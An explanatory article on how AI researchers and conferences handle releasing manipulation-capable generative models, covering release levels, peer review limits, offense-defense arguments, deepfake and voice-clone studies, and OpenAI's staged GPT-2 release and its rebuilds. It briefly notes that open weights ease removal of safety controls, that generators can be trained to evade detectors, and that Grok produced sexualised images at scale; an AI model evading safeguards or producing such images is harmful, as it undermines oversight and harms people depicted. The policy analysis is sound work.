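# How AI conferences and researchers handle publication of generative models that can be used to manipulate people

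## What a generative-model paper releases, and who decides

A generative model is an AI system that learns patterns from text, images, sound or video and then produces new material of the same kind. Most people use these models to write, translate or make pictures. Some models are manipulation-capable, meaning they can imitate real people, fabricate credible content or persuade people at scale. These abilities often have both good and bad uses, which researchers call dual use. For example, voice cloning can give speech back to a patient who has lost it, but scammers can also use it to pose as someone's grandchild and ask for money.

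AI researchers usually post their papers online for free, and often post the software and the finished model too. Since 2019, some researchers and conferences have tried to make exceptions for work that could do harm. They have released models in stages, withheld parts, asked authors to write about effects on society and sent worrying submissions to ethics reviewers. How much did these measures change what people built, released and misused, and how much did they change only the wording of papers and where the work appeared? To follow the evidence, a reader needs to know what a project can release and which of those things a conference can stop.

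### Text, faces, voices and conversation

The argument started with GPT-2, a text generator that the AI laboratory OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could extend an opening passage into a coherent story or article. OpenAI's staff feared people would use GPT-2 to flood the internet with fake text, according to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community.

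A deepfake is a generated or altered picture, video or recording of a real person. Developers have built simple deepfake apps on top of general image generators. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have used such apps to make intimate images of others without their consent. Minors are among both the users and the victims.

Voice models can read a new sentence aloud in a particular person's voice. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an expert review, lists generated audio among the material criminals use for scams, fraud, blackmail and extortion.

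AI systems can persuade people in conversation without impersonating anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

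### What a misuser gets from each release

In a typical project, as Shevlane describes it, researchers change a familiar method of training a model, test the result on standard tasks and write it up. They end up with a paper, the code that ran the experiment, the training data and the trained model. They can share the model as a file or run it for other people as a service.

The paper alone gives a misuser an idea, some instructions and evidence that the approach works. The evidence is easy to underrate because it lets anyone copying the system know in advance that it can be built. They still need skilled people, data and computing power. An independent rebuild by people who never received the original is called a reimplementation, and it is a constant threat to any plan that relies on withholding something.

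Shevlane notes that good training code sometimes makes it easy to produce a model very similar to the one in the paper, though for a large model the computation can take many weeks and thousands of dollars or more. Incomplete code helps much less. Solaiman and colleagues write that code is largely unrunnable for outsiders if it depends on software libraries that only the original organisation has. This obstructs honest and malicious attempts to copy the model equally.

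Training data can't generate content by itself, but releasing it saves anyone copying the model from having to collect it, and a collection of faces or voices is sensitive in its own right. However, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) counts training data among the things outsiders need to analyse a model's risks, so withholding it makes that analysis harder.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can skip the training, run the model on their own machines, where nobody monitors the output, and adapt it with far less data and computing power than the original training took. According to Solaiman, downloading the weights also makes it easier to weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, another summary of the 2026 expert review, reports that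 misuse of models with public weights is harder to prevent and trace.

Someone who has a model's file may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest models with public weights, took at least $200,000 worth of graphics chips. A small model derived from the Chinese system DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer. A fraudster who needs one convincing voice may not need the largest model, so the cost of hardware offers the least protection where a small model is good enough.

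With hosted access, users receive a model's outputs and the owner keeps everything else. A good interface removes the need for technical skill, which lets in misusers who could never have set up a downloaded model. But the owner can see what people do, limit how fast they do it and cut them off, none of which is possible once somebody has downloaded the weights. OpenAI used such controls with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. For example, it banned targeted political messaging and monitored how customers used the model.

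### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, arranged the options for releasing a model on a scale of six levels. The scale is based on generative systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the owner can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Everything | Google's image generator Imagen |
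| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | Watch for misuse between steps | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Inputs and outputs through a website or chat program | Filter, monitor, revoke access | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries from the user's own software, sometimes adaptation of the model | The same, with limits on the rate of use | GPT-3 at its first release |
| Downloadable | The weights, with some other components missing | Very little after the download | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
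| Fully open | Every component, including the training data | Almost nothing | EleutherAI's language model GPT-J |

An API lets one program send requests to another. Solaiman separates APIs from websites because an API lets outsiders do more research. The owner keeps the weights in both cases, so both are hosted access in the broad sense.

Across the range, developers can also choose whether to give access to everybody or only to people who apply and accept conditions, which is called gated access. Gating works fairly well for a hosted service, because the owner can revoke access, but less well for a download, because an approved researcher can pass the file to another. Solaiman still thinks gating a download is worthwhile as a barrier, and gives a cautionary case from 2022. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights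 later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

The six levels in the table do not quite form a single scale, because staged release describes a timetable while the others describe a form of access, and a developer can combine the two. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides release more cleanly into content (what is released), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). These categories can describe a plan such as "the paper now, the weights in six months, to universities only", which does not fit any single level in the table.

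They also observe that even in 2019, when openness was the professed norm, few researchers always published a system that others could run, and many left out the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication. Their reasons were often practical or commercial. Here, "withholding" means publishing a paper without its weights, code or data, whatever the motive, so withholding alone is poor evidence that researchers were worried about misuse. The same doubt applies to the broader trend. Solaiman found that closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies, but those companies had products to sell as well as safety reasons to hold back.

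### How a paper gets into a conference

AI researchers publish mainly in conference papers. The most prestigious general conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), and fields such as computer vision have their own. Acceptance matters a great deal to researchers because employers ask for publications at these conferences by name and laboratories consider them in promotion decisions.

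Authors submit a short paper without their names on it. Other researchers review it, also anonymously. An area chair, a more senior researcher, oversees the reviewers' discussion and recommends a decision. Reviewers with ethical concerns can raise an ethics flag, which sends the paper to a separate group for comment.

The authors then respond to the reviews. At NeurIPS (2026), they first write a response, then everyone discusses it, and finally the reviewers and area chair talk without the authors. Authors cannot submit a revised paper during these three phases. They can only promise changes, which appear in the final version if the conference accepts the paper.

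The number of submissions to NeurIPS leaves little time for each case. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) counts 21,575 valid submissions to the main track, up from 9,467 in 2020, and 5,290 acceptances. The chairs had 20,518 reviewers and concede that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced people and makes the process noisier.

Shevlane reports that reviewers generally welcome a link to code, and NeurIPS encourages authors to supply it. Researchers therefore have a career reason to share more, whether or not they believe in open science.

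Rejection often only delays publication. Authors cannot have the same paper under review at two conferences at once, but after a rejection they can submit it to the next one. Trying again is sensible because the decisions are partly luck. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, cites an experiment in which two independent NeurIPS committees reviewed the same 166 submissions and disagreed on whether to accept 25.9% of them. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track devoted to refutations, describes a paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that won a best paper award at ICLR in 2025. The rejected paper's senior author said its key contributions had not changed significantly.

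Some rejected papers never reappear elsewhere. Huang searched Semantic Scholar, a database that includes preprints, for 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found 77.1% of them. The missing papers were concentrated among rejected submissions that nobody had reposted. Huang matched papers by title similarity, so a paper that reappeared under a very different title could be counted as missing.

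When a rejected paper is resubmitted to another conference, the new reviewers may not know about the earlier objections. NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if its authors opt in, and tells its reviewers not to look for previous reviews. ICLR releases rejected submissions with their reviews. In a survey for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 28.4% of authors said this practice sometimes keeps them from submitting to a conference.

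### What a conference can and cannot stop

Authors can publish their work without waiting for the conference by posting a preprint, a version that has not been peer reviewed, usually on the server arXiv. ICML lets authors post preprints and give talks about a paper while it is under review, as long as they do not advertise it as an ICML submission. ICML keeps the submission private during that period, even though the same text may already be public elsewhere.

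Researchers can release a model months before a conference decides whether to accept their paper. For NeurIPS's 2026 conference, full papers were due on 6 May and decisions on 24 September, according to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*. A group that posted its preprint and weights on the day of the deadline would have had them in circulation for 20 weeks before the program chairs, the researchers in charge of the programme, accepted or rejected the paper. ICML's review period is shorter, from 28 January to 30 April, but three months is still ample time for people to copy a file. If the paper is rejected, the preprint stays on arXiv, and the model stays on GitHub, the code-sharing site, or wherever else the group posted it.

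NeurIPS can respond to violations of its code of ethics by rejecting a paper, revoking its publication after the conference, passing the authors' names to other conferences, informing their employers and imposing penalties at future meetings. A doctoral student would take any of these sanctions seriously because they all affect a researcher's standing in the field, but they give the conference no direct control over a model's files. They matter little to an anonymous developer who never wanted a conference paper, or to a company that would rather have a product. Even for authors who care about the sanctions, the pressure is strongest while the decision is pending. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that after a rejection the original reviewers "lose that leverage".

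In practice, the authors and their employers decide what to release. Some employers have a procedure for this. Google, for example, said in a 2019 statement quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya that it reviews research for potential abuse before making it available. Once the work is out, the authors lose most of their control over it. Shevlane observes that under the conference system they can demand a citation from anyone who uses their ideas, but cannot forbid the use, and ordinarily have no way of knowing who is building what.

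### Four outcomes a norm might change

A publication norm could have an effect at four points, and success at one of them says little about the next.

It might change **what authors write**, including the harms they mention, the uses they recommend and the tone in which they describe a risky application. Wording is the easiest thing for an author to change. It is also the easiest for a researcher to measure, since the drafts are often public. Shevlane found cases at NeurIPS in 2021 where new wording was enough to settle an ethical objection, with no change to the technique.

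It might change what authors build. They could drop a capability, add a safeguard or choose a different project. Evidence of this is almost inevitably thin, because a project abandoned early leaves no paper to study.

It might change what they release. Anyone can check whether a repository contains the weights and whether access to them is restricted. The motive is harder to establish, for the commercial reasons already given, and someone else's reimplementation can undo the effect.

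Finally, it might change **what misuse follows**, which is the outcome people outside the field care about and the hardest to observe. The owner of a hosted service can check its records, but nobody keeps records of a model running on a stranger's computer, and a fake recording isn't labelled with the model that made it. Even a good count of incidents wouldn't show what would have happened under a different release. Suppose a laboratory withholds a voice model and another group publishes an equivalent one a month later. The laboratory's release has changed, but after that month a fraudster has the same tools as if the laboratory had published its model. This is called displacement, because the capability comes from another group instead, and the norm has delayed it by only a month.

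## Whether publication helps misusers more than defenders

Holding research back for fear of misuse makes sense only if publishing would help misusers more than it helps the people trying to stop them. A paper on voice cloning, for example, can help both a fraudster imitating a company director and a bank trying to recognise the imitation. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that decide which effect is larger. They consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it, and accept that the general benefits of open science could still outweigh a loss of security.

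### What decides the balance

Publication gives misusers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another. A state propaganda unit, for example, may employ people who can build a text generator unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release by its most capable misuser, since many others have less talent and computing power. How much publication helps misusers also depends on what is released. Many groups can rebuild a model from a paper, but few outside the research community could have come up with the idea.

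Researchers often argue that publishing their paper makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this argument from their analysis because, if every group accepted it, every group would publish and each could truthfully call its own contribution harmless. They ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is good advice for a conference, which sets rules for thousands of papers at once, but it is less useful to a laboratory whose competitors have already decided to publish.

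Misusers also have to be able to use what they read. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) traces the steps for voice cloning. A scammer has to realise that cloning would help, and may have to convince a boss that it is worth the money. Then somebody has to get the system running, which might take a machine-learning expert, a programmer or no specialist at all, depending on what the researchers released. A gang that already runs phone scams can add a cloned voice without changing much else. Finally, the method has to make money. If banks catch most of the calls, the gang may go back to its old methods.

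A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply its findings but not to discover them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what the researchers release. A new idea helps highly capable groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, because experts could write their own from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train the model. Publishing a paper without the model's weights may stop a small-time fraudster but do little to stop a state.

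The same tests apply to defenders. If they already know about a danger, a paper that warns of it adds little. Large online platforms employ many AI researchers and may well reach the relevant insight first, so they gain less from someone else's publication. The benefit also depends on how many more people will work on a defence, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to spread. Some knowledge that helps attackers barely helps defenders. One of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples is a design for a uranium centrifuge, which does not help anyone build a better bunker.

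### Why disclosure works for software

Much of the early debate about publishing language models used terms from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a name for this practice. OpenAI's critics used the same analogy to argue for more openness. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first dismissed the idea that such models were dangerous. He later accepted that they were and argued that researchers therefore needed access to them, as in information security.

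Shevlane and Dafoe explain why the practice suits software. Somebody else will probably find the flaw anyway. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates then deliver it to users who may never have heard of the problem. This process still works fairly well. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, the makers of the Chrome browser fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports to software makers, allows 120 days.

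AI could weaken the case for publication even in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used an AI model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. The slow part of the work used to be finding flaws, and is now checking, reporting and fixing them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repairs as a queue. If flaws arrive faster than an organisation can deal with them, finding more no longer reliably improves security. This is still a prediction, because *SoK* found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix.

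Misusers can exploit a published flaw until it is repaired, and some technical flaws have no quick patch. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The remedy is to move to newer standards, and the two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

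### Why human judgement is harder to patch

In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to remove. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person in about 80% of cases. They recognised cloned voices as artificial only about 60% of the time.

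The obvious defense is to warn viewers that a video is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with 673 people. In the first, 75 participants saw a deepfake of a local official admitting to taking a bribe, after being warned that it was fake. Of these, 52 accepted that it was fake, but 28 of the 52 (54%) still judged the official guilty because of what the video showed. Background noise covered the confession in the version shown to a comparison group, and only 12% of that group judged him guilty on the basis of the video.

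In the second experiment, the warning cut the share of viewers who relied on the deepfake from 86.5% to 47.1%. But when the researchers put the same warning on a real recording of the confession, the share who relied on it also fell, from 89.7% to 65.8%. A software patch rarely has a side effect like that. However, the official was fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have been judging a character in a story. People might be more careful when judging a real person.

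Automatic detection could spare people the effort of judging for themselves, but Shevlane and Dafoe see two difficulties. First, misusers can train a generator to evade a detector, or discard the outputs it catches. Grover generates fake news articles, and its developers found that the articles left after such filtering were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many new examples. Second, a detector that works in the laboratory may be impractical elsewhere. Catching the fake chief executive might have required software that listened to everybody's calls, which might also have raised false alarms about ordinary conversations.

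Defenders can sometimes change the systems scammers use instead of changing how people behave. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that callers in the US could easily make a call look as if it came from a family member. Stopping this would make voice scams harder without teaching anyone to distrust a familiar voice. But phone companies may not spend the money until the public is worried, and the publicity that worries the public may also give scammers the idea.

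Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason from the properties of the field and do not measure harm. The experiments on voices and warnings support one step of the argument, that flaws in human judgement are hard to fix, but they don't show how much a given paper helps a fraudster.

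### The case for openness

People who favour openness argue that it spreads the benefits of research and lets scientists check and extend one another's work. They also argue that outsiders cannot hold laboratories to account unless they can see what the laboratories are doing. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that restricting publication can give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI.

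Published weights are particularly useful to defenders. Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that researchers can test a model with the same tools attackers would use and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Some safety research requires examining the model's internals, which hosted access usually doesn't allow. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt a model that its developer had no commercial reason to improve for them.

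Many advocates of openness also distrust the motives of companies that withhold models. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) calls this the pretext problem, because a company can exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that suits its business. Crootof, a law professor, thinks developers can explain what a system does and why they are withholding part of it, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible. However, outsiders can't test claims about a model they have never used, which limits how well they can judge.

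### The case for restraint

The strongest argument for restraint is that researchers can publish withheld work later but cannot take back what they have published. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe an "access ratchet", in which a capability becomes much harder to deal with once it is easy to use and has proved profitable for misusers. The absence of misuse so far is therefore weak evidence that a capability is safe, because misuse may begin only when somebody builds a convenient app.

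Crootof worries that political and market incentives favour immediate, concrete benefits over distant or widely spread risks. On this view, a researcher deciding alone, near a deadline and without agreed principles, will tend to publish. However, Crootof does not think researchers should always choose caution. Nobody can rule out every future misuse, so a strict demand for safety would block a great deal of beneficial work.

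It is also difficult to decide when to withhold research. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "slow drip" of small advances with no obvious stopping point, and warn that two results that look harmless can become harmful when combined. Conferences can easily miss both problems because they judge one paper at a time. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, one objection was that its text was too hard to steer for use in propaganda, but other researchers soon began to make generated text easier to control. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a paper by the family of models it is likely to lead to.

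Whittlestone and Ovadya trace much of the dispute over restricting publication to different beliefs about how large the risks are, how well restriction works and how soon much more powerful systems will arrive. Evidence could, in principle, settle some of these disagreements.

### How much risk open models add

Recent work mostly assesses marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a danger compared with what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, describes a high-level consensus that openness should be evaluated this way. The result can depend on what the release is compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage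 points below OpenAI's best closed model, but Chinese models that anyone could already download did about as well.

By that comparison, the release added little. But gpt-oss-120b then became part of what was already available, so the next developer could make the same argument for releasing a slightly stronger model. A series of releases can add a large risk even if no single release does. Shevlane and Dafoe asked for a field-wide policy to avoid this problem.

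Open weights make safeguards easier to remove and may also help misusers find ways to attack similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Tse and colleagues add that misusers can remove any label marking the output as AI-generated. They think the risk from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because of the cost of hardware and expertise. It is still unclear how much extra harm results, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

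Sexual deepfakes provide some of the best evidence. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a site where people share adapted models and images. Stability AI trained the first version on web images that included pornography, then filtered adult material out of the training data for the second. Searches for explicit content returned at least 179,345 results for the first version and 128 for the second. For a later version, SDXL, the company appears to have resumed training on explicit images, and the count rose above 300,000.

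Kamachee and colleagues caution that changes in the models' design or in users' tastes may explain part of the difference. Users could also keep the first version, and some said they had abandoned the second because it couldn't produce explicit images. So the figures are good evidence that a developer can change what people do with a particular model, but they don't show that total abuse fell.

Kamachee and colleagues still reject the argument that safeguards are pointless once one unsafe model is public. Many people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill, and a small obstacle may put them off. The researchers compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. They don't ask developers to stop releasing weights, and they acknowledge that closed systems can fail badly too.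 Grok, a closed system, produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at its peak.

### What a delay is worth

Many release plans only postpone publication, and an example with invented numbers shows what a delay can achieve. Suppose that withholding a voice model prevents 20 units of harm a month but adds 15 because defenders cannot study the model and so stop fewer attacks. The net gain is 5 units a month, or 25 after five months. If the developer gives vetted researchers access and the added harm falls to 5 units a month, the net gain is 15 a month, or 75 after five months.

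The calculation is the number of months multiplied by the difference between harm prevented and protection lost. In a third case, defenders lose more than misusers do, so that difference is negative.

| Invented case | Harm prevented per month | Protection lost per month | Result after 5 months | Result after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside has access | 20 | 15 | +25 | +50 |
| Vetted researchers have access | 20 | 5 | +75 | +150 |
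| Defenders depend heavily on the model | 20 | 25 | −25 | −50 |

Doubling the delay doubles the net benefit or harm of withholding a model, but it doesn't turn harm into benefit. Agreeing on a shorter delay therefore can't settle a disagreement about which of the two withholding causes. Giving defenders access can change whether withholding helps or hurts, because it changes the net effect of each month of delay.

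This holds only while the monthly figures stay the same, and in practice they change. Suppose in the first case that the model leaks to criminals after three months, while honest researchers still lack it. Withholding has gained 15 units by then, but for the next two months it prevents nothing and still loses 15 units a month, so the five-month total is a loss of 15. If a reimplementation instead became available to everyone after three months, both figures would drop to zero and the gain would stay at 15. Developers may not have long before a reimplementation appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from November of that year, put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking.

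The calculation also leaves out lasting defences. Suppose that, after release, misuse causes 20 units of harm a month until phone companies finish a defence, and 8 a month afterwards. Suppose also that the defence takes four months to build once the companies can study the model. With immediate release, the total harm over two years is 240 units. With a five-month delay in which nobody can study the model, it is 200, because the companies still need four months after the release to build the defence. If they have access during the delay, they finish before the release and the total is 152. A developer in this position would do better to time the release by the defenders' progress than by a fixed date. One option Ovadya and Whittlestone list is for the developer to withhold the model and reassess the risk every two months or so, based on how far the defences have progressed.

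## Staged release of text generators

In 2019, OpenAI tried to gain time by releasing its text generator GPT-2 as four models of increasing size over almost nine months, looking for signs of misuse along the way. Other groups built similar models in the meantime, and each had to decide whether to wait for OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

In 2018 a group of mostly Oxford and Cambridge academics and OpenAI staff published a report on malicious uses of AI. In it, they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing their findings or withhold them. In its charter, published the same year, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

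A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane, who conducted interviews from 2019 to 2021, that staff became worried about GPT-2 by playing with it. Some people told the employee not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. A month or two later, he generated false stories about Brexit while waiting in an airport and sent samples to his colleagues, who found them alarmingly good.

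OpenAI also had reasons beyond GPT-2. Its staff expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted the field to get used to withholding work before it really mattered. They also wanted to act before Google. A Google blog post in January 2019 had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting applications of a related system, and OpenAI's staff assumed that Google would release such models in the usual way.

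OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, or parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI published a paper, some of the code and the smallest version, but withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the training data. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the release, lists fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media as the main concerns.

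| Month in 2019 | Size of the version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The paper and part of the code |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a model contract for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and the final report |

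Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI could see what people did with a weak version before it released a stronger one. In February it looked as if OpenAI might never release the larger versions. The company first used the term "staged release" in May.

### Objections, and a dinner in March

The announcement annoyed many AI researchers. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was now dangerous because it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching group fast.ai published the next day, examined how much scale was involved. The new model had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained in a month on eight graphics chips. Many other groups could afford something similar.

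Shevlane thinks competitors will see any lab that tries staged release as seeking credit. AI advances in small steps, so a lab that calls its model newly dangerous is also calling it a breakthrough. OpenAI made this worse by briefing journalists before most researchers could try the model.

OpenAI's need to point to something new about GPT-2 also narrowed the discussion. Large language models can help a government monitor what people write, for example, but withholding GPT-2 would have made little difference to surveillance because Google's BERT, which was already public, was about as useful for it. OpenAI therefore talked about text generation.

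In early March OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and charities, invited researchers and managers to dinner to discuss the problem. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary company that had made a risky advance, such as a video generator or a tool for finding software flaws. They had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, data and trained model (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, 2019).

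Guests repeatedly said that one company's refusal to publish might delay similar work elsewhere by only a few months or years, so a panel should ask what defenders could do in that time. Many also thought it was easier to prevent harm when planning a project than after finishing it.

In a survey of 20 researchers afterwards, some favoured openness in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. They did agree that any restrictions should follow common rules. The guests disagreed about whether company laboratories should check for malicious uses before publishing, though Shevlane reports that one senior manager left wanting to look into such a check.

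### What OpenAI learned between releases

OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, as a copy or through an interface. Under the contract, partners could use the model only for an approved project and could not pass it on. They had to report every four weeks and submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

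Kreps and McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. For their first study, they picked the most readable outputs by hand. About 66% of readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible. About 75% found those from the two larger versions credible, a rate statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. The second study used an automated process, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Readers gave the three versions average credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10.

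OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest version. But most of the increase came with the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, so the study was more useful for deciding whether to release the largest version than whether to release the 774-million one. Kreps and McCain also found that readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

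The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The adapted models produced fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector missed most of it but almost never flagged human writing. So if it flagged even one or two per cent of an account's posts, an investigator would have good reason to suspect a language model. The other two partners, the universities of Oregon and Texas, studied bias and the detection of adapted models.

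OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in everyday use would probably need 99.9% or more. If a platform checked a million posts written by people, a detector that was wrong about 5% of them would flag 50,000 as machine-written, compared with 1,000 for a detector that was wrong about 0.1%.

OpenAI's staff looked for misuse by reading forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, from people who showed little technical understanding, but it had died down by mid-May. They found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this method would miss governments and sophisticated criminals, and add that several governments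 had experimented with language models.

### The rebuilds

The first serious rival to GPT-2, a fake-news generator called Grover, appeared in late May 2019. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had modelled it on GPT-2 and built it in several sizes, in a project that took about two months. Grover could write an article to match a headline and web address entered by a user. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans.

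Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that the biggest danger lay in withholding such models, because researchers would then have no way to counter one when somebody else built it. His team had turned Grover into a detector that caught 92% of Grover's own articles, which he considered a sufficient defence for the time being. He still withheld the largest generator from the public, partly to avoid upsetting colleagues who disagreed. However, the team published all the training code, and Zellers gave the largest model to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google.

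The argument that defenders need the generator is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's best detector used a model that doesn't generate text, and it outperformed a GPT-2 detector of the same size. Training a detector requires examples of the generator's writing, but OpenAI had published those in May without the larger versions' weights.

In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to. His technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), puts the work at about 200 hours and his own spending at €600 to €800. Google gave him the rest of the computing for free. Leahy told Shevlane it was worth about $43,000.

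OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, and two researchers who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper called Leahy to explain their worries about disinformation. He found them friendly but still meant to release the model. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI. Shlegeris told him that GPT-2 itself probably wouldn't do much harm, but that it mattered whether researchers got into the habit of respecting one another's caution before somebody built something truly dangerous. Leahy didn't want to become famous as the first person to break that norm.

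His model turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum* (2019) he compared it with GPT-2 on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On three standard tests GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that it wrote as well as even the smallest GPT-2. Withholding it therefore kept very little from misusers, though he thought an expert might have used it as a shortcut to a better model. He had also already released another model slightly larger than OpenAI's May version of GPT-2.

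After Leahy's attempt failed, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, they put it online for anyone to download. It performed slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second largest. *OpenGPT-2* (2019) reports that the team adapted Grover's published code and had no previous experience with language models. It argues that many others could do the same, so releasing the model would mainly help defenders.

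They estimated that training cost about $50,000. The whole project used about $500,000 worth of free Google computing because they trained ten models, and the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

Salesforce released CTRL in September. It had 1.6 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2, and was easier to steer. A user could, for instance, ask for text in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. This weakened the objection that generated text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda.

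Besides making the usual case for openness, the Salesforce researchers argued that nobody could rely on scientists to restrain themselves and that a model's effects depend mostly on what others later do with it. Shevlane finds the first argument circular because it uses researchers' lack of restraint to justify a release they could have chosen not to make.

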